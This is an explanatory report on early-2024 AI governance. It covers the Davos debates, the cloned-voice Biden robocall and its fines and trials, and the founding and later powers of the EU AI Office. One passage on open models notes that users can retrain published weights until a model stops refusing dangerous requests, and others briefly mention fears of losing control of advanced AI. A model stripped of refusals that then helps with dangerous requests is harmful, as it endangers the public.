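# AI governance in January 2024: the Davos debates, the fake Biden robocall, the EU AI Office and the US cloud customer rule

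## AI policy at the start of 2024 and the debate at Davos

AI governance consists of the laws, official standards, international agreements and company commitments that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Until 2023, most of it was voluntary principles. The success of ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, brought the subject to the attention of heads of government, who made three major promises within six weeks in late 2023.

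On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies dozens of tasks, many with deadlines of 90, 180 or 270 days. The 90-day tasks were due on 28 January 2024. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and the Commerce Department to propose a rule on foreign customers of US cloud companies. On 1 and 2 November the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to keep meeting but made no other binding commitments.

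On 8 December 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a political deal on the AI Act. The act bans a few uses of AI, puts duties on the makers of high-risk systems, and adds separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. In January 2024, the Parliament and the member states still had to adopt the text, and the European Commission still had to set up the AI Office that would oversee those models.

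The US and the EU both used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models needed most attention. Biden set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, while EU negotiators agreed to presume that models trained with more than 10^25 posed a "systemic risk". Compute appealed to regulators because a developer knows the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities, and because more compute had so far tended to produce more capable models. But compute is only a rough guide to ability, and a fixed threshold becomes less reliable as better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

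The World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation that brings politicians and company heads together, held its annual meeting in Davos from 15 to 19 January 2024. The Forum cannot make rules, but its meeting gives a good view of what powerful people thought AI rules should achieve. AI was one of the meeting's four main themes and filled about 30 sessions (Pomeroy and Myers, 2024, *AI*).

### The risk survey and the jobs estimate

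The Forum published its *Global Risks Report 2024* on 10 January, before the Davos meeting. In September and October 2023 it had asked 1,490 experts from business, universities, government and civil society to rate the likely impact of 34 global risks on a severity scale from 1 to 7. They gave each risk one rating for the next two years and another for the next ten.

The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report 2024 ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk over two years, ahead of extreme weather. Over ten years it ranked fifth, one place above the adverse outcomes of AI technologies. The two-year ranking was higher in large part because close to three billion people were due to vote in that period, and new AI tools let people without technical skill make convincing fake voices and pictures. The report warned that such fakes could lead voters to reject election results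 and the governments they produced. The ranking is an average of opinions about severity, and does not measure how much harm false content had done or how likely it was to swing a vote. On 21 January, two days after the Davos meeting closed, voters in New Hampshire got a robocall in a cloned version of President Biden's voice.

On 14 January the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that almost 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, and about 60% in advanced economies, where more people do desk work. The IMF's economists counted a job as exposed if the abilities it requires overlap with things AI can do, whether or not AI threatens the job. They then considered whether people would probably stay in charge of the work, as with a judge or a surgeon, or whether software could take over its main tasks, as with a telemarketer.

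In *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*, Whiting (2024) reports that Gita Gopinath, the IMF's second-in-command, said at Davos that about half of the exposed 40% would become more productive and the other half "will have a hard time", with lower wages or lost jobs. The estimate has no date and does not predict unemployment. Employers' plans were more modest. In a survey of 4,700 chief executives by the consulting firm PwC, 14% expected to lay off staff because of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

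### What the speakers asked for

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was the hardest on the companies. On 17 January he told the meeting that every new version of generative AI raised the risk of serious unintended consequences, and that some powerful technology companies were pursuing profits with "a clear disregard for human rights, personal privacy, and social impact". (Some press reports had "reckless", but the United Nations' *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing* has "clear".) His larger complaint was that governments still had no effective global strategy for AI, even though everyone at Davos was discussing it. He said geopolitical divisions kept countries from acting together, whereas even the Cold War powers had managed arms control and nuclear hotlines. He wanted the UN to act as convenor and governments to work with companies on managing the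 risks of current AI development and watching for future harms. He also asked for an effort to get the technology to poorer countries.

Li Qiang, China's premier, spoke on 16 January. He discussed AI governance after his speech, in answers to Klaus Schwab, the World Economic Forum's founder, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), though most news reports placed the remarks in the speech itself. The prepared text, which the Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024) gives in full, mentions AI once, in a list of technologies spreading through the Chinese economy. In his answers, Li called AI a double-edged sword and said that humans must control the machines and that AI development needed a red line that nobody may cross. As the Associated Press pointed out in the Daily Herald's *AI is the buzz, the big opportunity and the risk to watch*, he did not say where the line should run. Almost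 any government could therefore agree to it.

Li said in his prepared speech that technology should not become a means to "restrict or contain" the development of other countries. He did not name any country, but the United States had tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China three months earlier.

Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, spoke the same morning and discussed disinformation and AI separately. On disinformation, she cited the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes large internet platforms responsible for the content they promote. On AI, she called herself a "tech optimist" and talked mostly about industry. She said Europe had nearly 200,000 software engineers with AI experience and a huge advantage in industrial data. The Commission would open its supercomputers to start-ups so they could train their own large models. She argued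 that by dealing with high-risk uses such as real-time biometric identification (for instance, picking people out of a crowd by their faces), the AI Act would build trust and leave companies free to innovate everywhere else. *Ursula von der Leyen's speech to Davos in full* (World Economic Forum, 2024) contains nothing on the Act's duties for general-purpose models and no request for global AI rules.

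The two company heads people most wanted to hear both favoured some form of regulation. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, told Schwab on 16 January that the technology industry had to consider unintended consequences alongside benefits and could no longer wait for damage to appear. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he suggested that developers test large models rigorously before launch, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Regulators would then judge each application by its risk, so that health rules would cover AI in health care and financial rules would cover AI in banking. He called global norms "very desirable" but was unsure about a new agency.

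Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended gradual release on 18 January. He argued that people learn what a system is good and bad at by using it, so a company should release a series of imperfect models and correct course along the way. He said this would also give institutions time to work out rules while the stakes are still low. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that sells each model in the series. Altman also admitted, against his own case, that existing techniques for alignment, which means getting a model to act on the values its makers intend, would probably not work on much more powerful systems and that somebody would have to invent new ones.

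### Present harms or future systems

Much of the talk in Davos had moved on from human extinction. The Washington Post's *The Davos Elite Embraced AI in 2023. Now They Fear It* (2024) described leaders who worried about fakes, lost jobs and a wider gap between rich and poor countries. The argument for putting these problems first is that they had already begun, so regulators could study real victims and incidents. Regulators also often had suitable legal powers, and the 2024 elections would take place before questions about superintelligence were likely to be settled.

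Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave a technical reason to worry less about the rest. He said on stage on 16 January that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were "saturating" because they had used up nearly all the public text on the internet. By his estimate, the biggest models had trained on about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of roughly two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and takes in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10^15 bytes in total. That is 50 times as much data, and the child understands far better how the physical world works. LeCun said machines would need new designs that learn from the senses, which might be one year away or ten.

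People who put advanced AI first consider the consequences if a guess like that is wrong. They argue that society can recover from a bad election or a wave of layoffs, but may not recover from losing control of a system that improves itself, and that a law passed after that point would be no use. Nadella, who called deepfakes and bioterrorism "here and now" issues, also made this argument, saying that safety measures and regulation to guard against loss of control have to be in place before anybody uses large amounts of compute. Altman's admission about alignment supports acting early too. If the methods for controlling stronger systems did not exist yet, people needed to work on them before those systems arrived.

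The disagreement was largely about the speed of progress, and LeCun's fellow panellists did not share his view. Aidan Gomez, who runs the model developer Cohere and helped invent the design that language models use, said that developers were not done with scaling. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, noted that scores on a standard test of language models had risen from the 40s and 50s to about 90 in two years. He expected some slowing but no plateau. Language models have kept improving since then, as Gomez and Lee expected, though LeCun may still be right that a better design exists.

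Policymakers do not need to rank present and future harms in a strict order, because the two call for different tools. Present harms call for rules on how people use AI, and future ones for tests and compute thresholds. Biden's order and the AI Act each contained both. The two camps compete for officials' attention, and in an election year the visible harms had the better claim on it.

### Open models

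LeCun also argued for open models because he did not want a few private firms to control AI assistants. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model and change it. Meta released its Llama models this way. LeCun said that within a few years people would get nearly everything they read or watch through AI assistants, and that a handful of companies on the US West Coast could not serve every language, culture and set of values. He argued that people need a variety of AI systems for the same reason they need a varied press, and that the way to get it is to have open base models that local groups adapt. He added that open research had driven the field's fast progress. Meta is one of those West Coast companies and had a commercial interest in weakening rivals that sold closed models, but that does not make the argument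 wrong.

In the World Economic Forum's transcript, only the moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, makes the case against publishing model weights, and he does so half as a joke. The argument deserves more serious treatment. A company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a user who is trying to design a pathogen, and can fix the model when it finds a flaw. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, because copies are everywhere. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The company therefore can't reverse a mistake in an open release, as it usually can in a closed one.

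LeCun answered that a ban would slow everyone down while "the bad guys" got the technology anyway. This argument holds if they can get an equally capable model elsewhere. In January 2024 the most capable models were closed, so publishing one would have given them a more capable model than they could otherwise get.

The other panellists agreed with LeCun that openness was valuable but disagreed with him about how far it should go. Gomez and Lee wanted companies to be free to keep some models closed, and Daphne Koller, who runs the drug discovery company Insitro, agreed so long as there was a strong base of open ones. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, disputed LeCun's claim that basic infrastructure naturally ends up open. Chip designs, for example, are closed even though everyone builds on them. A society therefore has to choose openness, and Ng thought that lobbyists in Washington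 were pushing for the wrong choice.

Thompson suggested that Biden's order was already doing this, since no small open-source company could afford the legal work of reporting its safety tests. The order's thresholds are evidence against that, because the duty to report began at 10^26 operations for most models, and no publicly known model had reached that level. A compute threshold is a fair compromise in this disagreement. The worry about concentrated power is mostly about everyday assistants, while the worry about danger is mostly about the few most capable models, so a government can leave everyday assistants open while it scrutinizes the most capable models. The EU negotiators did something similar when they exempted open models from some of the AI Act's duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

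### Whether China must take part

Hardly anyone at Davos argued in public for leaving China out of AI discussions. Caixin's *China Looms Large Over AI Discussions at World Economic Forum* (2024) reported that policymakers and industry experts said China had to be included. Jeremy Hunt, the British finance minister, said on Altman's panel that AI would become a force for bad if it turned into a tool in a superpower race, with much of the energy going into weapons. He saw talking to China as one way to prevent that. Li agreed, and Business Recorder reported his appeal for countries to work together without "camp-based division or confrontation".

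The case for excluding China appeared more in policy than in speeches. The US government was restricting chip sales to China to keep its lead, and a government that sees AI as a contest has little reason to share what it knows about testing or controlling advanced models. It also cannot easily check whether a rival is keeping its promises about software. Another concern was that writing rules with a state that censors its internet could legitimize censorship. Hunt shared the concern about values. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he says that global AI standards must reflect liberal democratic values, just before saying that the West must talk to China.

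Those two statements are compatible only if the talks stay narrow. Governments that disagree about free speech can still agree that nobody should use AI to build a nuclear weapon, which was the example Hunt raised with Altman that morning. Guterres's Cold War comparison supports this, since the superpowers signed arms control treaties even though they barely trusted each other. An AI agreement would be harder to verify, however, because inspectors and satellites can count missiles, but nobody in 2024 had an equivalent way to check a trained model.

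The narrow approach produced some results. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a red line of the kind Li had left unspecified.

### The calls for global rules since

Guterres got new UN institutions for AI, but no binding rules. In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement with a chapter on AI. Guterres returned to Davos in January 2025 and gave much the same warning about ungoverned AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2025* (2025). In August 2025, UN members created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments.

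Li went from asking for cooperation to organising it on Chinese terms. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reported that in July 2025 Li announced a Chinese-led body to promote global cooperation and open-source development, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. LeCun had given nearly the same warning about Silicon Valley. By June 2026 Li was more worried about control, and told the Forum's summer meeting that failing to keep governance up to pace could have serious consequences, according to The Star's *Li* (2026).

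The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but it binds only those who do business in the EU. That September the EU, the United States and Britain signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, which China did not sign. The summits that began at Bletchley continued, and at the Paris meeting in February 2025 China signed the closing declaration while the United States and Britain refused.

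Nadella's consensus on norms went no further than such declarations. *AI takes center stage at Davos*, by Nover, describes a stronger idea that Altman floated shortly before Davos in a podcast with Bill Gates. He suggested a global agency for "super-powerful systems", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but no government has founded such an agency.

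## The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire

New Hampshire held its presidential primary on Tuesday, 23 January 2024. President Biden stayed off the Democratic ballot because the state had refused to let South Carolina vote first, as the national party wanted. Local Democrats asked voters to write in his name. On the evening of 21 January, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in which Biden seemed to tell them not to vote on Tuesday.

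Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden. Phillips's campaign denied any part in the scheme, and Kramer said the campaign had not known about it.

### How Kramer made the calls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, reconstructed the operation from emails, text messages and an interview with Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools, at 8:57 am on Saturday 20 January. The script accused Republicans of luring Democrats into their primary, called this "a bunch of malarkey" (a favourite Biden word for nonsense) and told listeners to save their vote for November. The advice was false, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.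 The magician made the recording with ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software and sent back two versions at 10:13 am, and Kramer's father paid the magician $150 for the work.

Kramer then needed a number to show on voters' phones in place of the caller's own, a practice called caller ID spoofing. He wanted a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he found one in the write-in campaign's public filings, under its treasurer's name. Fortune (2024) identified the treasurer as Kathy Sullivan, a former head of the state Democratic Party.

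Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of telephone numbers, to place the calls. He sent it a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to expect about 25,000 calls, starting at 6:15 on Sunday evening. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of a sister company, Life Corporation, which passed the calls to Lingo Telecom, the telephone company that put them on the public network. Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m.

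The first puzzled voter called Sullivan at about 6:17 p.m., and ten more calls came in by eight. The message had also given her number as the one to call to be removed from the list. She spent that night and the next day telling as many people as she could that the message was fake, and on Monday morning she reported it to the state attorney general.

### How investigators traced them

Spoofed calls can be traced, although Kramer told the magician that they could not. Spoofing changes only the number that the recipient sees, and each telephone company still has a record of which company handed it the call. The Industry Traceback Group, a telephone industry body that the FCC has chosen to run such searches, starts with the company that delivered a call and asks each company in turn where it got the call. By 31 January the search had reached Lingo, which named Life as its customer. Life's reply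 to an FCC subpoena, dated 7 February, pointed to Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. The magician told his story to NBC News later, on 23 February.

The United States already had a system that should have made the calls look suspicious. Under the technical standards known as STIR/SHAKEN, the company that puts a call on the network attaches a digital signature and one of three grades, called attestations. Grade A means the company knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number shown. Grade B means it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number, and grade C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The company at the receiving end checks the signature to confirm who gave the grade and that nobody changed the number on the way, but it can't tell from the signature whether the grade was justified.

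Lingo gave the calls an A grade, which made other companies less likely to spot them as spoofed (FCC, 2024). The correct grade was at most a B, because Lingo knew its customer, Life, but had not verified that Life could use Sullivan's number. Lingo relied on a one-page form in which Life made general promises about its numbers, according to the *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* (2024).

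Lingo insisted that it had followed all the rules and industry standards. Nathan Simington, a Republican FCC commissioner, thought it had probably met the industry standards. He complained that the commission had left the details to the industry, had never said how carefully a company must check, and was now creating a rule through a fine. He still voted for the proposed penalty, but wanted the FCC to write a clear standard at once. His objection to the procedure was reasonable, but an A-level attestation already meant that the link between customer and number had been verified, and a customer's blanket promise doesn't verify that link. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million, half the proposed fine, and agreed to stricter know-your-customer checks, similar to those that banks make.

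### Which law caught what

Prosecutors, regulators and voters used several laws against the robocall, and legislators had written all of them without AI in mind.

| Law | What it forbids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in Caller ID Act | Showing a false number in order to defraud or harm | The FCC fined Kramer $6 million |
| FCC caller ID authentication rules | Vouching for a number without proper checks | Lingo agreed to pay $1 million |
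| New Hampshire criminal law | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | A jury acquitted Kramer |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Many calls with an artificial or recorded voice, unless the recipient has consented | $500 for each of three voters, tripled |
| New Hampshire laws on political calls | Hiding or misstating who is behind a call | $2,000 for each of three voters, tripled |
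| Voting Rights Act | Intimidating, threatening or coercing voters | Liability, and part of the basis for an injunction |

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for making the calls appear to come from Sullivan's telephone number. The same law would have applied if a human impressionist had read the script, but not if Kramer had played the cloned voice from his own number. FCC staff verified the false number on 3,000 of the calls. The commission charged its usual $1,000 for each, then doubled the total because Kramer had acted deliberately and done serious harm. It could have charged up to $14,067 a call. The commission treated the cloned voice as evidence that he meant to deceive people and as a reason for a heavier penalty.

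Simington dissented from the final fine in September 2024 without giving reasons, although he had voted for the same amount in May. The likely explanation is the Supreme Court's decision between the two votes in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, which held that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, could not impose fines for fraud without a jury trial. Simington then announced that he would vote against every FCC fine until the commission had worked out what the ruling meant for its own powers, as Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024) reported. A case about toy advertisements on children's television prompted his announcement. The FCC's majority replied that its fines worked differently, according to Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition*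 (2024).

In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the FCC's procedure for issuing fines, but its reasoning makes the Kramer fine look much weaker. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the court found that an FCC fine isn't binding until the Justice Department sues and wins at trial, where the defendant can have a jury. Until then, a person can ignore the fine without owing interest or any further penalty. The department has five years to sue, which in Kramer's case means until September 2029, and a jury would give no weight to the FCC's findings.

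Neither the FCC nor the Justice Department has announced that Kramer has paid, or that the government has sued him for the money. Such penalties often go unpaid. *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid*, an article from In Compliance, cites an older Wall Street Journal count in which the government had collected about $121 million, or 8%, of $1.5 billion in robocall and do-not-call penalties since 2004.

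### The ruling on AI voices

The FCC's other response did deal with AI. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". On 31 January, ten days after the robocall, FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel proposed declaring that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The commissioners agreed unanimously on 8 February. The ruling made it easier for state attorneys general to go after such calls.

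The FCC's ruling put AI robocalls under the same limits as other robocalls, though many headlines called it a ban. Campaigns may use a cloned voice to call people who have consented. They may also send recorded messages to landlines without consent, according to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide*. Kramer's message was a recording, so the 1991 law covered it even without the ruling. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold a live conversation, since a company could argue that nothing in such a call is prerecorded. It has been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law.

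### The two trials

New Hampshire first charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, as The Record's *FCC levies fines for robocall campaign that used AI-generated Biden voice clone* reported in May 2024. By his trial in June 2025, he faced 11 of each. Kramer admitted arranging the calls, so the dispute was about how the law applied to them.

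Kramer's lawyers said the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the national party had refused to recognise, was a straw poll and not a real election. They also said he had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden had not entered the primary and the message never gave Biden's name. Kramer testified that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. The jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can tell whether one of these arguments persuaded the jurors or they thought the state had failed to prove some part of its case.

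The League of Women Voters, a group that encourages people to vote, and three voters who got the call had meanwhile sued Kramer and the three companies in federal court. The companies settled. Kramer never answered the suit and did not attend the hearing, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, in which a court treats the plaintiffs' factual claims as true because the defendant has not contested them.

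In October 2025, a magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) recommended $7,500 for each voter. The federal robocall law provides $500 and two New Hampshire laws on political calls provide $1,000 each, and the judge tripled the $2,500 total because Kramer had acted knowingly. The court entered the default judgment late that year, with an injunction against similar calls. The three awards total $22,500, less than half of one percent of the FCC fine, but the voters do not have to wait for the Justice Department to act.

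Kramer's acquittal is compatible with the civil judgment against him for the same calls. The criminal jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The cases also involved different laws, and the civil claims about robocalls and false caller ID did not depend on whether the primary was a real election or whether Biden was a candidate in it. Only the jury heard Kramer's side, so the federal judgment is weak evidence about his motives. The judgment is legally weakest on the Voting Rights Act claim, because courts disagree about whether private citizens can sue under the relevant section. The magistrate judge assumed they could, without deciding the point.

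### Did he mean it as a warning?

Kramer compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to expose its flaws. Some of the evidence fits that comparison. He told investigators that he chose Sullivan partly for her press contacts and "knew" that she would "blow it up". The calls made national news within a day, and new rules followed.

But he said all this after the magician had exposed him. On the Monday morning, when the story was already in the news, Kramer texted the magician a link to an article and the word "shhhhhhh". The magician said that Kramer also asked him to delete their emails. Kramer then kept quiet for five weeks and admitted his role three days after the NBC report. If he had wanted only to warn people, he could have tested the recording on volunteers, or come forward on Monday, before the polls opened, so that nobody missed voting because of the call. Publicity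 may well have been one of his aims, but the stunt worked only if voters believed the message, and he did nothing to correct it.

### What deepfakes have done to elections

Nobody has shown that the robocall changed turnout. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate with about 64% of the vote. There were too few calls for a small effect to show up in the results. If one call in twenty had kept a voter at home, the Democratic primary would have lost about 480 votes out of roughly 120,000. The three voters who sued all recognised the fake and voted, but they may not be typical, since somebody who believed the message would have had no reason to sue.

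Wider research also suggests less danger than experts saw just before Davos, when they ranked false information as the world's worst short-term risk. In an experiment published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented Americans with invented scandals about a politician. Deepfake videos convinced nearly half of them, but text and audio versions of the same stories were as convincing. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and concluded that generative AI had made little difference to the results. Campaigns struggle to change votes by any method, and false stories mostly reach people who already want to believe them.

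Older technology can serve the same purpose as Kramer's $150 recording. In 2020, two conservative hoaxers sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in largely Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. They were fined about $5.1 million, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

The strongest reason for continued worry is that a fake that appears a day or two before a vote leaves little time to correct it, and a few changed votes can decide a close race. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, pulling out of the race. Connolly won with about 63% of the vote, so the case provides little evidence of how such a video would affect a close race. Researchers also find it much easier to count fakes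 than to measure their effect on voters, and private calls and messages are the hardest to count.

### American rules since

The United States has no general federal law against deepfakes in election campaigns, and no equivalent of the EU's duty to label them. In 2024 the FCC proposed one rule requiring callers to disclose their use of AI and another requiring the same of political advertisers on radio and television, but it had adopted neither when Brendan Carr, a Republican, became chairman in January 2025. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, decided in September 2024 that it did not need a new rule because its existing ban on fraudulently posing as a candidate covers any technology.

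More than half the states have passed laws of their own, most of which either require a label or ban deceptive fakes close to an election. New Hampshire passed its law within months of the robocall. Bans are harder to defend in court than label requirements because the Constitution protects much political falsehood and nearly all satire. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws. Labels, however, may not work very well. In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake confessions with a warning that the video was fake, and many still let the confession influence their judgment of guilt.

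Congress did pass a law against sexual deepfakes. In late January 2024, fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post got tens of millions of views before the company removed it. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish such images of real people without their consent and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

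In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group that planned to spend $175 million on that year's congressional elections, asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices on mobile phones without consent. Its president, David McIntosh, argued that political speech deserves at least as much freedom as the rules already give calls about parcels and doctor's appointments. *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the group also objected to the word "robocall", because a person would start each call before an AI agent took over and interviewed the voter. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, said the change would bring chaos just before the election.

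Kramer's call would still have been illegal under the spoofing law after the change. But that law, unlike the consent rule, requires proof that the caller meant to defraud, cause harm or wrongly gain something. An FCC spokesperson said the commission had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), and the consent rule was still in place on 28 October, six days before the vote.

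## The decision founding the European AI Office

On 24 January 2024, three days after the New Hampshire robocall, the European Commission founded the AI Office. It did so before the AI Act became law, while the European Parliament and the member states were still examining the text, as Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’* (2024) reported.

The Commission wanted preparations to start "as soon as possible", according to recital 8 of the decision (recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU legal text). It therefore relied on the political deal and kept the option of revising the decision once the Act was law. The hurry made sense because, under the deal, the duties on model developers would begin a year after the Act came into force. By then officials would need written guidance, an agreed code of practice and staff who could test a model.

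On the same day, the Commission presented a support package for AI start-ups, including the access to EU supercomputers that von der Leyen had talked about at Davos.

### Tasks without powers

Article 3 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) required the Office to develop tools and benchmarks for measuring what general-purpose models can do, especially the largest ones. The Office also had to monitor how companies applied the rules and watch for unforeseen risks. It would investigate suspected breaches by collecting complaints, evaluating models and helping the Commission prepare a decision. It would also encourage codes of practice, in which companies and officials work out in detail what a general legal duty requires.

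Article 2 also gave the Office the job of supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe. A regulator that also promotes an industry may be too lenient with it, but regular contact with developers teaches officials how the technology works.

The decision gave the Office no power to compel or fine anybody. The Commission can organise its own departments as it likes, but only a law can put duties on companies, and the Parliament and the member states had not yet adopted the AI Act. Until they did, a developer could refuse the Office's request for test results.

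The Commission also gave the Office modest resources, without asking for a new budget. Under Article 8, the Office's officials would come from staff who already worked on AI in the Commission's digital department or whom the department could move from other work. The Digital Europe Programme, an existing EU fund for digital technology, would pay for contract staff and running costs.

### How independent should it be?

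In early January, officials had still not settled how much autonomy the Office would have. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* described a draft obtained by the news site Euractiv. The draft gave the Office a separate budget line but left open whether it would have its own political objectives or work as an extension of the unit responsible for the AI Act.

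The final text was close to the second option. The Office is not a separate agency but part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's department for digital policy. It follows that department's annual plan. The AI Act later gave the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, which relies on the Office to do the work.

A separate agency could have chosen its targets without worrying about the Commission's other business, which includes trade talks with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The US government does put pressure on European regulators. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had signed the founding decision, from entering the country because of his part in EU rules for online platforms. But an agency would have needed its own law, and its director would have been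 open to the same kind of pressure. Because the Commission had a year to prepare, it had a good practical case for keeping the Office in-house.

### From the decision to the first duties

The member states' ambassadors unanimously endorsed the AI Act on 2 February 2024, after months of negotiations that *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (Munch, 2024) called "fierce". France, Germany and Italy had argued the previous autumn that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March and the Council, where the member states' ministers vote, on 21 May, according to European Sources Online.

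In June 2024 the Commission organised the Office into five units, covering regulation, safety, robotics and research, innovation policy, and uses of AI for the public good. Lucilla Sioli, a Commission official, became its head. The Commission planned for about 140 staff.

Since 2 August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Systemic risks include cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological or chemical weapons.

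The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, kept the negotiators' threshold of 10^25 operations for presuming that a model belongs to this stricter group. Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

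6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the threshold, so Llama 3.1 falls into the stricter group even though Meta published its weights.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is less capable than expected from the figure. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the stricter group, for example because the model has very many users, and it can change the threshold as the technology changes. These exceptions make the threshold less crude, but applying them requires officials who can judge individual models.

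The Office spent much of its first year helping independent experts write a code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more questions. This incentive to sign was weak for the first year because the Office could still only engage with companies informally.

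### The AI Omnibus

The EU amended the Act before the Office's enforcement powers began, mainly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, moved the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

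The Omnibus gave the Office more to supervise. The Office now has sole charge of most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise most other systems, along with some in specially regulated sectors.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), for the systems it supervises, the Office can carry out on-site inspections and recover its costs when it establishes a breach. It also receives providers' reports of serious incidents involving these systems. If a national authority asks the Office to act against one of them, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

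Under central supervision, a company that offers one chatbot across Europe deals with a single regulator and cannot benefit from being based in a country with a weak one. But if the Office is slow or short of staff, no national authority can step in.

### The powers since August 2026

The enforcement powers and the EU's duty to label deepfakes both took effect on 2 August 2026. A political consultant who used a cloned voice in Europe, like the one in Kramer's fake Biden robocall, would now have to disclose it.

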